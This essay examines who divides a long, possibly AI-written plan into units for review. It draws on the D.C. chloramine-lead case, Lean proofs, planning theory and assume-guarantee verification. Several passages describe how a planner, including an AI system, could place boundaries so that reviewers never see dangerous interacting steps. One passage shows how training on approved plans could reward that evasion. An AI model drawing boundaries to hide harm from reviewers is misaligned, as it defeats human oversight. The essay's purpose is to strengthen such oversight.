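# Who Chooses How a Superhuman Plan Is Divided into Steps for Review

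## Reviewing a long plan in pieces

Piecewise review means dividing a plan into parts, judging each part separately, and using those judgments to decide whether the plan may go ahead. For instance, a city reviewing a proposed hospital may send the structural drawings to one office and the fire exit plans to another, and perhaps no official reads the whole file.

People review long plans in pieces for two reasons. First, someone reading a plan of several thousand steps will have forgotten step 40 by the time she reaches step 2,000, and will probably not notice if the two conflict. Second, even a short plan may rest on chemistry, contract law and software, and a reviewer who knows only one of these has to take the rest on trust. Dividing the plan helps with both problems, since each part can be short enough to review in one sitting and can go to someone who understands it. But neither reason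 settles where to divide the plan, and that choice determines which steps any one reviewer sees together. The choice matters more when the plan comes from an AI system that plans better than its reviewers, because it can write plans that are longer and harder to follow than anything a human colleague would submit.

### The open agency model

The open agency model, proposed by Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, relies heavily on plan review. People give a goal, as a prompt, to several generative models, which write competing plans, most of which are never used. Other systems criticise and compare the plans and help to select one. Task-specific agents then carry it out in increments, under schedules and budgets, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler offers this as an alternative to a familiar picture of advanced AI, in which a single system has its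 own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans, and people must somehow control it from outside. His model separates roles, though he allows that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them.

Drexler thinks the model best fits jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which call for many skills over a long time. Plans for such jobs are also the most likely to be too much for a single reviewer. Under the model, reviewers will always have a written text, since the agents that carry out a plan must be able to read it, and Drexler adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". He is more guarded about whether people will be able to read the plans too. Readable instructions also don't ensure that anyone understands the whole plan, since a contractor can carry out an instruction even if nobody has understood what it will do in combination with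 another one forty pages earlier.

Drexler's post leaves open how evaluators should divide up a plan too large for any one of them to review. His earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), argued that real tasks favour finer-grained decomposition and that human oversight adds value to design work. But that decomposition divides the work of designing, and a division that suits designers may not suit reviewers, who want steps that affect each other to go to the same reviewer.

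The open agency model permits a very capable AI evaluator to read the whole plan, which could avoid the difficulty. People would then rely on that evaluator's judgment about plans they cannot check themselves. If they had good reason to trust it, how the plan is divided would matter much less. Piecewise review is for cases where the reviewers people have most reason to trust are weaker than the system that wrote the plan.

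### A plan with twelve steps

Suppose a water utility proposes a plan of twelve steps. Step 3 switches the disinfectant in the pipes from free chlorine to chloramine. Step 9 ends the use of a phosphate that keeps lead from dissolving out of old pipes. The other ten steps have no bearing on lead. Either change is acceptable on its own, but together they can let lead into the drinking water.

There are respectable reasons for both steps. Chloramine forms fewer of the byproducts that chlorine leaves in water, some of which are suspected carcinogens. An inhibitor costs money and sends extra phosphate to the sewage works. Washington Aqueduct and CH2M HILL's *Desktop Corrosion Control Study* (2004) cites a 1998 estimate that an inhibitor would cost Washington's two treatment plants $314,000 a year, less $60,000 saved on lime, and would raise the phosphate reaching the sewage works by at most 10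 percent. Utilities do consider stopping the inhibitor, and Crispin and Crossen's *What to do about orthophosphate after removing lead service lines* introduces a discussion of what they need to know first.

The *planner* is whoever proposes the plan and wants it approved. In this example the planner is the utility, but in other cases it is a person or an AI system. The *reviewer* decides whether the plan may go ahead, and may be a person, a team or an AI system weaker than the planner. A *step* is the smallest action that the written plan lists separately, and a *unit* is a group of steps that one reviewer judges together in one sitting. A *division*, or decomposition, assigns every step of the plan to a unit. For example, the utility might put steps 1 to 4 in a unit on treatment, steps 5 to 8 in a unit on construction and steps 9 to 12 in a unit on operating costs.

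The line between two units is a *boundary*. A reviewer sees the steps on her own side in full and only a summary of the rest, called the *interface description*. For the reviewer of operating costs, it might read "disinfection brought into line with federal limits on byproducts", which is true but does not mention chloramine. An *interaction* is an effect that two or more steps have together and none has alone. The release of lead is an interaction between steps 3 and 9, and the division just described puts two boundaries between them.

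Who might choose the division?

- The planner can submit the plan already cut into units, which is the likely outcome if nobody arranges anything else.
- The reviewer can cut it up, a task on which experiments with people approving AI agents' plans have some bearing.
- A fixed rule, such as "every step that touches water chemistry goes in one unit", can settle the matter before anyone has written the plan.
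- A computation can trace which steps depend on which and group them accordingly.
- Chance can assign the steps.
- An opponent, like the rival system in a debate between AI systems, can attack the planner's division and offer another.

### How far the chemistry holds

The example borrows from Washington, D.C., where the Washington Aqueduct, the Army Corps of Engineers operation that treats the city's water, replaced free chlorine with chloramine in November 2000. The Cadmus Group's *Review of the Interim Optimal Corrosion Control Treatment for Washington, D.C.* (2007), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned, describes what followed. Regulators track the 90th percentile of tap samples, the level that one sample in ten exceeds. It rose from 8 parts per billion of lead in one monitoring period to 75 in the next, which ended in June 2002. The federal action level, above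 which a utility must respond, was 15 at the time, and a later final rule lowers it to 10 (EPA 2024). *Out of Plumb*, a 2009 overview, cites company records in which more than 4,000 homes tested above 15 parts per billion and hundreds above 300.

The explanation lies in the crust inside the pipes. According to EPA's August 2007 fact sheet, *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, the city raised its chlorine levels in the mid-1990s to control bacteria. The extra chlorine probably turned the lead on the pipe walls into lead dioxide, which barely dissolves as long as the water stays strongly oxidising. After the city switched to chloramine, which oxidises less strongly, the lead dioxide changed into other lead compounds that dissolve more readily, particularly in the low and fluctuating pH of Washington's water. Orthophosphate, the usual inhibitor, forms a lead phosphate that hardly dissolves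 under either disinfectant.

An experiment at Washington University in St. Louis comes close to testing the pair of steps directly. *Keeping lead out of drinking water when switching disinfectants* (2020) reports that Yeunook Bae, Daniel Giammar and their colleagues ran simulated Washington, D.C., water with free chlorine through six lead-pipe systems for 66 weeks, until the pipes had grown a similar crust. They added orthophosphate to three of the systems for 14 weeks, then switched all six to chloramine. Without orthophosphate, lead rose from 5 to more than 100 parts per billion within five days and never fell below 80 in the next 30 weeks. With orthophosphate, it stayed below 10.

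In the example's terms, the untreated pipes before the switch correspond to a utility that goes without the inhibitor but keeps chlorine, and the treated pipes after the switch correspond to one that adopts chloramine but keeps the inhibitor. Both had little lead, and only chloramine without the inhibitor produced the contamination. The city's own record is consistent with this, since the aqueduct has added orthophosphate since August 2004 while still using chloramine, and EPA (2015) reported that nine in ten samples had 4 parts per billion of lead or less. Not every corrosion treatment would have worked. EPA's *Summary of Research Relevant to the D.C. Lead Issue* reports that in test loops the city's water authority built from old D.C. lead pipes, orthophosphate reduced the release of lead under chloramine, but raising the pH with lime did not.

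The example nonetheless simplifies the chemistry and departs from the history. Washington had not been using an inhibitor, so the real counterpart of step 9 was a decision not to start using one, rather than a cancellation. According to the Cadmus Group, the aqueduct studied inhibitors in 1998 and stayed with lime, and EPA approved that choice in February 2000, nine months before the switch to chloramine.

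A utility that stopped its inhibitor but kept free chlorine might not be safe immediately, either. In *Free Chlorine Can Inhibit Lead Solder Corrosion via Electrochemical Reversal*, Mazzola, Lopez and Edwards (2024) found that soldered copper joints in one test water released more lead with chlorine and orthophosphate than with chlorine alone. Orthophosphate can apparently hinder the formation of lead dioxide. Pipes with a long history of phosphate may therefore lack the lead dioxide crust that protected Washington before 2000, and could release lead until one forms, though the example assumes this doesn't happen.

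This account of the switch also reduces several causes to two. EPA blamed a combination of past chlorine levels, pH and the new disinfectant, with lead service lines as the main source. Korshin and Liu (2019), in *Preventing the Colloidal Dispersion of Pb(IV) Corrosion Scales and Lead Release*, suspended lead dioxide particles in water and found that natural organic matter affected lead release far more than the dose of chloramine did. A tenfold increase in organic matter raised the release more than eightfold. Their tests followed loose particles over days, not pipes over months, so they do not overturn the account, but they suggest that the same two steps could be harmless in one city and dangerous in another. Phosphate helped in these tests too. A small dose cut the lead in the water after a week from 510 to 140 micrograms per litre.

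### Accidental and self-serving divisions

As far as anyone has shown, what happened in Washington was an accident. Thomas Jacobus, the aqueduct's general manager, told The Washington Times (2004) that if chloramine was the cause, "we didn't know it at the time". His position gave him a reason to say this, but the chemistry of the day supports him. The federal lead rule assumed that a different type of lead compound dominated the crust in the pipes, so the standard reasoning didn't account for a protective layer that a new disinfectant could break down. When Washington Aqueduct and CH2M HILL telephoned twelve other utilities, none reported a direct link between chloramine and lead. This was weak evidence that no link existed, because two of the twelve still used free chlorine, and Norfolk, which had switched in 2001, was adding orthophosphate. The lead rule governed the corrosion decision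 and the limits on byproducts governed the disinfectant decision, so the two could be considered separately without anyone having a motive to separate them.

Information is the natural remedy for accidents of this kind. In its *Simultaneous Compliance Workbook* (2020), EPA warns utilities that "seemingly unrelated changes" in treatment can affect lead, and lists questions to ask before making one. Under a 2007 revision of the lead rule, EPA also requires advance notice and approval of long-term changes in treatment. A reviewer therefore sees each change, but the requirement does not by itself ensure that the same reviewer sees both step 3 and step 9. Even an official who approved both, in different years, could miss the combination.

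Suppose the managers of the utility in the example have a byproduct deadline to meet and a deficit to close. They suspect that the two steps are incompatible and know that a chemist who saw both would object, so they put step 9 under operating costs. The resulting units are identical to those in the honest division, so a reviewer cannot tell from the units alone which division she has received.

A planner that doesn't know that certain steps interact will sometimes separate them and sometimes leave them together, so a checklist that catches some of these mistakes this year should catch a similar share next year. But if the planner gains from a misplaced boundary, its errors will consistently favor it, and they will change when the rules change. If the checklist covers changes to "treatment", for example, the planner will list the inhibitor under "procurement".

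Whether an AI planner gains from bad boundaries is a better test than whether it intended them, because it might benefit without scheming. For example, a generative model might write 100 plans and draw the boundaries without considering how steps interact. Twenty of the plans contain a pair of steps that are harmful together, and in ten of those a boundary happens to separate the pair. Reviewers reject the ten plans in which they can see the pair together and approve the other 90. Every harmful plan that passes therefore has a boundary separating the pair, although nobody intended this. If developers then train the model on the approved plans, they will also reward those boundaries.

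## Why the choice of steps matters less for proofs than for plans

Long mathematical proofs are also too much for one person to judge whole, yet mathematicians seldom worry about who divided one into steps. Proofs are easier to review in pieces because a complete check reaches the same verdict however the proof is divided. This doesn't depend on a proof having one canonical set of steps, since a proof of twelve lines can be divided in as many ways as a plan of twelve steps.

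### A three-line proof

Take the claim that the square of an odd number n always leaves remainder 1 on division by 8.

1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Therefore n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1.
3. Either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8, and n² leaves remainder 1.

These three lines can be divided among reviewers in five ways: all together, each alone, or any one alone and the other two as a pair. Suppose three reviewers take one line each. The reviewer of line 3 accepts line 2, which someone else is checking, and checks only whether line 3 follows from it. If all three approve, the claim holds for every odd n. The other four divisions would have led to the same verdict, because reviewers would have checked the same three inferences. If line 2 had ended in "+ 3", its reviewer would have had reason to reject it under any of the five divisions.

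Logicians call rules of inference *sound* if they lead from true statements only to true ones. Sound rules suit piecewise review because, when line 3 of a proof is derived from line 2, a reviewer can check that step from the exact wording of those two lines alone. The interface description can therefore be line 2 itself rather than a summary. Adding more lines later can't stop line 3 from following from line 2.

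The guarantee depends on how the pieces join. All the reviewers must have the same line 2, and nobody may justify line 1 by appeal to line 3, since circular reasoning proves nothing even when each inference is valid. A clerk could check both points without knowing any algebra. Reviewers must also check every step, and every inference must be explicit. The guarantee doesn't cover loose arguments in prose, which can have a flaw that no critic can locate. It is only probabilistic for probabilistically checkable proofs, where a verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places.

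### Proofs without lemmas

Most long proofs use lemmas, intermediate results that the author proves separately and then relies on. Two authors may choose different lemmas. If there were a standard way to remove them, the lemma-free version might count as the proof's true structure.

Gerhard Gentzen found such a way in the 1930s. In his formal system, a rule called *cut* permits the use of a lemma: if some assumptions prove A, and A together with other assumptions proves C, then all those assumptions together prove C. His cut elimination theorem gives a procedure that removes every use of this rule without changing the conclusion. The resulting proof contains only formulas built from parts of the assumptions and the conclusion. The result isn't quite canonical, because in classical logic the same proof can yield different cut-free proofs, depending on the order in which one removes the cuts.

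A cut-free proof, which uses no lemmas, can also be extremely long. If a proof uses a lemma twice, removing the lemma generally means writing out its proof twice. With a chain of 30 lemmas, each used twice in the proof of the next result, the full proof contains more than a billion copies of the first lemma's proof. Growth can be far worse in logic with "for all" and "there exists". George Boolos's *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) gives an inference that takes about a page to prove with cut, but whose cut-free proof nobody could write out within the lifetime of the universe. The choice of lemmas therefore determines whether anyone can check a proof, but doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows.

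### Two proofs written by AI systems

In 2026 two companies published very long proofs in which AI systems chose most of the lemmas. Both are written in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every inference, and a program called Lean's kernel checks each one.

Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a simplified form of Andrew Wiles's original argument that mathematicians had already set out. They wrote nearly all of the 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and they revised their choices as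 they went. On the tenth day, for example, one agent replaced a statement that called for hard analysis with an algebraic version.

The agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform on which every theorem is a card with a fixed statement. An agent can prove a card by importing other cards, including unproved ones, and the platform marks the first card as proved once all the imported cards have proofs. Normally people audit a project's goal, definitions and main milestones, and agents add whatever lemmas they like in between. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that this is safe because "the trusted object is not the agent's chosen decomposition". People instead trust the kernel, which has to accept a proof of each audited statement.

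A bad lemma can therefore waste effort, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted. On the last day of the Fermat run, one agent approved a lemma after arguing through a case that it should have computed. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. If both had missed it, the kernel would have rejected every attempted proof of the lemma, and the theorems that relied on it would have remained unproved. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists other problems with long AI formalisations, in which "statements drift, dependencies tangle" and local repairs damage work elsewhere in the project. These problems can prevent a project from finishing, but a finished proof that passes a complete check has overcome them.

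Prove2Me compiles each card against only the statements it imports, so a "proved" mark on the final theorem did not show that the cards fitted together. To check this, Anthropic's team recompiled all the cards outside the platform, then built the whole tree as a single Lean project. One of the agents' conditions for the recheck was that no chain of cards should lead back to itself.

People were more involved in the other proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the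 map of 108 milestones that Axiom gave its agents at the start. It is less clear who drew up the map. The main text of Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, credits Axiom's engineers and mathematicians with the milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, but the article's summary credits the AI system. Either way, the agents must have chosen most of the finer steps, because the finished code has 2.05 million declarations.

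Mathematicians had been reviewing the classification one article at a time for decades. The formalisation still turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve. In the most serious case, a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem failed, and Axiom proved what it needed another way. Readers had missed an invalid inference inside one article, and they could have missed it just as easily if the article had been twice as long, so the division into articles didn't cause the oversight.

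The choice of lemmas still affects how much work a proof takes and how easy it is to read. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) describes finding the right ones as "still more of an art than an automated process". In the Fermat proof, where agents proved each card in isolation, roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat another statement word for word, and over 300 files declare the same basic lemma. Better lemmas would have made the proof shorter and easier to read, but they would not have made it more correct.

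### The statement and its definitions

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

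This check is short for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A separate tool confirmed that Anthropic had proved the intended statement. The theorem would have meant the same thing even if the agents had defined some advanced concept oddly in the proof.

Readers have more to check in the classification, because its statement mentions the groups on the list and Lean needs a definition of each. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. In November 2026 he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no family. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. The proof is evidence because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

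Mismatches do happen elsewhere. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main result, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. To catch mistranslations, Chen and colleagues have an AI agent translate each audited statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, so that a person can compare the two. Readers must also trust the kernel. Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, so a second check is worthwhile, and the Fermat proof also passed an independent reimplementation of the kernel.

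### Safe steps that are unsafe together

Even if every step of a plan met an agreed definition of "safe", the whole plan could still be unsafe, whereas a proof is valid if every step is valid.

In the water example, the only dangerous combination is chloramine without phosphate. The utility starts with chlorine and phosphate, so it takes two steps to reach that combination. If two reviewers each check whether one of those steps is safe given the current treatment, both will correctly say yes.

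Reviewers could apply a stricter test and ask whether each step is safe starting from *every* safe combination. If every step passes, no sequence of them can end in danger, and how the plan is divided doesn't matter. People who verify software use this method and call the protected condition an inductive invariant. But steps 3 and 9 both fail, since step 3 is dangerous if phosphate dosing has already stopped and step 9 is dangerous if chloramine is already in use. Reviewers would have to reject two changes that are each acceptable alone, or attach a condition such as "use chloramine only while phosphate dosing continues". The condition would work if somebody knew enough chemistry to write it and the reviewer of step 9 knew about it.

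### The Sussman anomaly

Researchers in AI planning have known since the 1970s that steps can undo each other. Their standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, which uses three toy blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move one block at a time, but only if nothing is on top of that block or the block it will be placed on.

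Suppose one planner has to put A on B and another has to put B on C. The first moves C off A to the table, then A onto B. The second moves B onto C. Each plan is correct for its half of the goal, but running one after the other fails in either order. If the first plan runs first, A is sitting on B when the robot needs to move B. If the second runs first, B is sitting on C when the robot needs to move C. Only one of the six possible orders for the three moves works, and it puts the second plan inside the first: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

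David McAllester and David Rosenblitt, in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (1991), described such conflicts in terms of causal links and threats. A *causal link* records that one step, or the starting position, supplies a fact that a later step needs. A *threat* is a step that could destroy that fact before the later step uses it. With the blocks, the starting position supplies "nothing is on B", which the robot needs to move B onto C. Moving A onto B would destroy that fact, so the robot must move B first. The starting position also supplies "nothing is on C", which the robot needs to move C to the table. Moving B onto C would destroy that fact, so the robot must move C first. These two constraints leave only the order that works. In general, if every need in a plan has a causal link and no threat remains, the plan will reach its goal in any order that its constraints allow.

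Proofs have no threats, because no line can make an earlier line false. Tom Bylander (1994) showed that in a standard planning language, deciding whether a goal is reachable is extremely hard in general (the problem is PSPACE-complete). But if steps only need facts to be true and never make any fact false, facts accumulate as lines do in a proof, and the problem becomes easy for a computer.

Searching for threats is hard when a plan is reviewed in pieces, because a reviewer has to compare each causal link with every step that might come between its ends, including steps in units she never sees. A computer can do this easily for a plan of twelve steps, but only for facts that appear in the plan's description. In Washington, the standard reasoning left out the protective layer on the pipes, so there was no link for the new disinfectant to threaten. A better order of steps would not have helped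 the utility in the example either, because it needs the phosphate for as long as it uses chloramine.

### Counting the divisions

A plan of twelve steps has eleven gaps between steps. If each unit must be a run of consecutive steps, each gap either has a boundary or doesn't, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to divide the plan. If units can also group steps that aren't consecutive, there are 4,213,597.

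These totals also apply to a proof of twelve lines, where every division gives the same verdict. For the water plan, the verdict can depend on whether steps 3 and 9 share a unit. If each unit must consist of consecutive steps, they share one only when there is no boundary in any of the six gaps between them, which is true of 32 of the 2,048 divisions. If any grouping is allowed, they share a unit in 678,570 divisions, or about 16 percent. Many of the divisions that separate them are silly, such as the one with twelve units of one step each, but a planner who wants to separate the two steps can easily find a sensible one.

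### Whether plans have natural joints

A planner would have less freedom if plans had obvious dividing points. Planning researchers have found some candidates. Julie Porteous, Laura Sebastia and Jörg Hoffmann (2001) proposed *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. In the blocks example, "nothing is on A" is a landmark, since A has to move and C is on top of it. Landmarks come from the problem and not from any one plan, so a planner can't change them by rewording its steps. Finding all of them can be as hard as planning, so programs look for only some of them. Landmarks also depend on the stated goals. If the water utility's goals are fewer byproducts and a balanced budget, its landmarks may have nothing to do with lead.

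Fazlul Hasan Siddiqui and Patrik Haslum (2012) looked for places where a finished plan can be divided. Suppose a robot with one hand picks up a cup, puts it down, picks up a plate and puts that down. It could deal with the plate first, but it could not pick up the plate while holding the cup. Their method, *block deordering*, groups the two cup steps into one block and the two plate steps into another, and drops the requirement that the cup come first. The blocks reflect real structure in the plan, and a reviewer could use them as units. However, blocks can contain smaller blocks, so someone must still choose how finely to divide the plan. The method also accounts only for effects that appear in the plan's description.

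People may see where one activity ends and the next begins. Darren Newtson (1973) tested this by asking viewers of a film to press a button whenever they thought one meaningful action ended and another began. In experiments of this kind, viewers agree on the boundaries far more than chance would predict, though not perfectly. Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and Gowri Iyer (2001) showed viewers films of everyday tasks, such as making a bed and assembling a saxophone, and asked the same viewers to mark both the largest and the smallest units that seemed natural. The boundaries of large units tended to coincide with boundaries of small ones, as if viewers saw smaller actions nested inside larger ones. But the experimenters had to tell viewers which size to mark, and Newtson found that viewers marked smaller units after something unexpected happened.

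These viewers were watching familiar kinds of action and had no reason to look for danger. If readers agree similarly about where to divide written plans, that might help reviewers notice a boundary in a very odd place. It would help less with the water plan, since most readers would probably find it natural to put the end of phosphate dosing under operating costs, away from the new disinfectant.

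## How a division into parts can hide an interaction

A plan can be drawn as a set of points and links, where each point is a step and each link is an interaction between two or more steps. A division sorts the points into units. Each reviewer sees the links that lie wholly inside her unit, plus any she can work out from the interface description. If a link crosses between units and the interface descriptions don't reveal it, no reviewer sees it, even if they all do their jobs perfectly.

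The water plan has twelve steps and one dangerous interaction, between steps 3 and 9. The shortest run of consecutive steps that contains both is seven steps long. If each reviewer takes a consecutive run of at most six steps, no one reviews both, wherever the boundaries fall. A unit containing only steps 3 and 9 would solve the problem and take a few minutes to read, but whoever proposed it would need some reason to put a disinfectant and a budget cut together.

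Twelve steps form 66 pairs. Dividing the steps into three units of four keeps only 18 of those pairs within a unit, so no reviewer sees both steps of the other 48. In a plan of 1,200 steps divided into 100 units of twelve, more than 99 percent of the pairs cross a boundary. These figures overstate the danger, because most pairs don't interact and a sensible division keeps together the pairs most likely to. But interactions among three steps are harder to keep within a unit than interactions between two. Three units of four contain only 12 of the 220 possible groups of three.

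Real reviewers will do worse than the model implies, because reading steps 3 and 9 together doesn't show a reviewer that they interact. She still needs to know the chemistry. A computer with a list of which steps interact could do better, and could even test every way of splitting a short plan in two, but someone would have to supply the list.

### Three ways to lose a link

The simplest case is the utility's own division. The treatment reviewer has step 3, the reviewer of operating costs has step 9, and both correctly report that nothing in their unit would release lead by itself. An *aggregation rule* then combines the verdicts on the units into a verdict on the whole plan. The obvious rule is to approve the plan if every reviewer approves her unit. The plan passes under that rule because nobody was assigned to consider the two steps together.

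An interface description can keep a division from hiding an interaction only if it includes the property that matters. Its author has to leave some details out, and she chooses which based on what she thinks the reader needs. For lead, the important property is how strongly the disinfectant oxidises, and an engineer summarising step 3 for an accountant has no obvious reason to mention it. Even a summary that named chloramine would help only a reviewer who knew what chloramine can do in old lead pipes.

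Effects can also be small enough to pass review in every unit but too large together. Suppose the utility's power supply can carry 100 kilowatts of extra load, and each reviewer rejects any unit that adds more than that. Three units that add 40 kilowatts each will all pass, though together they add 120. Someone who checked the units in pairs would also miss the overload, because any two add only 80 kilowatts and it takes all three to exceed the limit.

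The utility could avoid this by dividing the allowance in advance, with 33 kilowatts for each unit. The total then can't exceed 99, but reviewers will also reject a harmless plan in which one unit needs 50 kilowatts and the others need none. Dividing an allowance works for quantities that simply add up, and only if somebody thought to limit them. It would not catch the lead, because neither step 3 nor step 9 uses much of an allowance alone.

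### Checking each unit under stated assumptions

Engineers who verify software and hardware have a similar problem, because the work of examining every state a system can reach may grow exponentially with its size. They often check the components separately instead, and *assume-guarantee reasoning* is a formal method for doing so safely. In plan review, this would mean that a reviewer checks her unit under a stated assumption about the rest of the plan, and someone else has to show that the rest meets the assumption.

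Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, give the method in symbols. They write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is a component, P is a property that the whole system should have, and A is an assumption about M's surroundings. The statement is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also has property P. The simplest rule, for a system of two components, has two premises:

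1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

From these premises it follows that ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, where "true" means no assumption and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. The rule is sound because if M₂ ensures A in any surroundings, it does so alongside M₁, and P then follows from the first premise.

In the water plan, let P be "lead at the tap stays below the action level". M₁ is the treatment unit, which contains step 3, and M₂ is the rest of the plan, including step 9. The treatment reviewer can't approve step 3 unconditionally, but she can approve it under the assumption A that phosphate dosing continues for as long as chloramine is in use, which establishes the first premise. The other reviewers must then establish the second, but they can't because step 9 ends the dosing, so the plan doesn't pass. A reviewer can find this problem by checking step 9 against A, without knowing any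 chemistry.

If the assumption A is too weak, M₁ may not have property P under it. If A is too strong ("no other unit changes anything", for example), the rest of the plan will violate it for harmless reasons and reviewers will reject safe plans. In the method of Păsăreanu and colleagues, a learning algorithm proposes an assumption and a second program tests the first premise. If the premise fails, the algorithm tightens the assumption and tries again. If it holds, the program tests the second premise. When M₂ can violate the assumption, the program replays the actions that do so against M₁. If the replay violates P, the system is unsafe; otherwise the assumption was too strict, and the algorithm loosens it. For the finite models they consider, the procedure always ends with the right answer. In the water plan, step 9 would violate the assumption, and the replay would produce chloramine without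 phosphate.

However, the answer is right about the model, which may omit something that matters in the pipes. Good models of the surroundings are also hard to build. When Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large verification problems, they found that success depended on repeatedly building suitable simplified versions of the neighbouring components. These versions serve as interface descriptions, so the formal method needs good interface descriptions as much as informal review does.

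### Unstated and circular assumptions

An assumption offers protection only if the reviewer writes it down. If the treatment reviewer judges step 3 safe given the plant's current treatment, but reports only that it is safe, she has shown ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and reported ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, so nobody has the task of checking A. The reviewer of step 9 can make the corresponding mistake by assuming free chlorine without reporting the assumption. Both mistakes are easy to make because people rarely think to list what has always been true of a plant.

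Stated assumptions can also fail if they depend on each other. Suppose the treatment team commits to ordering phosphate if the budget covers it, and the budget team commits to covering phosphate if the treatment team orders it. Reviewers can verify both commitments and might conclude that the utility will buy phosphate. But both teams also keep their commitments if neither acts, in which case the utility buys none.

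Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a sound rule in which the reasoning returns to the component where it started. For two components, its premises are ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A₂⟩. M₁ appears twice, but the last premise has no assumption, so the reasoning can start there. For this rule to apply at the utility, the treatment team would have to order phosphate whatever the budget contained. The order would oblige the budget team to pay, and the phosphate would keep the lead down. The same reasoning can extend to any number of units, provided that one of the premises is unconditional.

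### Interfaces in an aircraft engine

Engineering firms have to manage interactions across boundaries whether or not they use formal methods. In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) studied a large commercial jet engine, Pratt & Whitney's PW4098. Its 54 components belonged to eight systems, and the company gave each component its own design team and grouped the teams by system. Experts on the engine identified 569 design interfaces, where one component depended on another, for example because vibration passed between them. The researchers asked the teams which other teams they had gone to for technical information during detailed design. For 220 of the interfaces (39 percent), there was no such direct contact between the teams. Jafari Songhori and Nasiry (2020) call this kind of gap a "hidden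 dependency".

Most of the gaps lay between groups. In an online supplement, Sosa and colleagues report that teams had been in contact for 81 percent of the 231 interfaces within groups, but for only 48 percent of the 338 between groups. The company had grouped the components sensibly, since pairs in the same group made up about 11 percent of all possible pairs but 41 percent of the interfaces. Even so, more than half of the known interfaces crossed a boundary.

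Across groups, teams had communicated about 54 percent of the strong interfaces, which mattered most, and 45 percent of the weak ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many of the strong interfaces for weak ones.

Pratt & Whitney also had its own version of an interface description, the Component Requirements Document, which teams updated regularly. In two cases, teams kept to the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. If they had met, they would have discovered that loads passed between their components in ways the document didn't define. These loads caused problems later.

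Two of the programme's major setbacks came from strong interfaces that teams in different groups had failed to deal with. The first put too much load on parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The second shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered it until the first engines had entered service, when it cost far more to fix. Missing a weak interface usually reduced performance or durability only slightly, but over the 25 to 30 years an engine may stay in service, small losses can lead to significant warranty or service costs.

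The 39 percent is not a rate of dangerous mistakes, because some teams got what they needed through a third team, and the comparison by Sosa and colleagues left out six integration teams that dealt with almost everyone. The difference between 81 and 48 percent also oversimplifies the effect of boundaries. Interfaces and contacts both cluster within groups, which by itself makes them less likely to coincide across groups. After the researchers allowed for this clustering, contacts followed interfaces more closely across boundaries than within them. Engineers in different groups had less contact overall, but three quarters of that contact corresponded to a known interface.

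A reviewer may have a harder task than these engineers, whose experts had already listed 569 interfaces. Another 74 contacts were between teams whose components had no listed interface. Of these, 25 linked two of the engine's more self-contained systems, and many of those 25 concerned interfaces the experts had missed. The teams could find these interfaces because they were free to talk to each other, an opportunity that a reviewer who receives only a fixed summary doesn't have.

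### From missed links to faulty cars

Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, linked gaps of this kind to faults in finished products. They calculated a *coordination deficit* for each vehicle subsystem at a major carmaker. The deficit is large when a subsystem has many connections to the rest of the car but its engineers communicate little with the engineers of the connected subsystems. Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty repairs.

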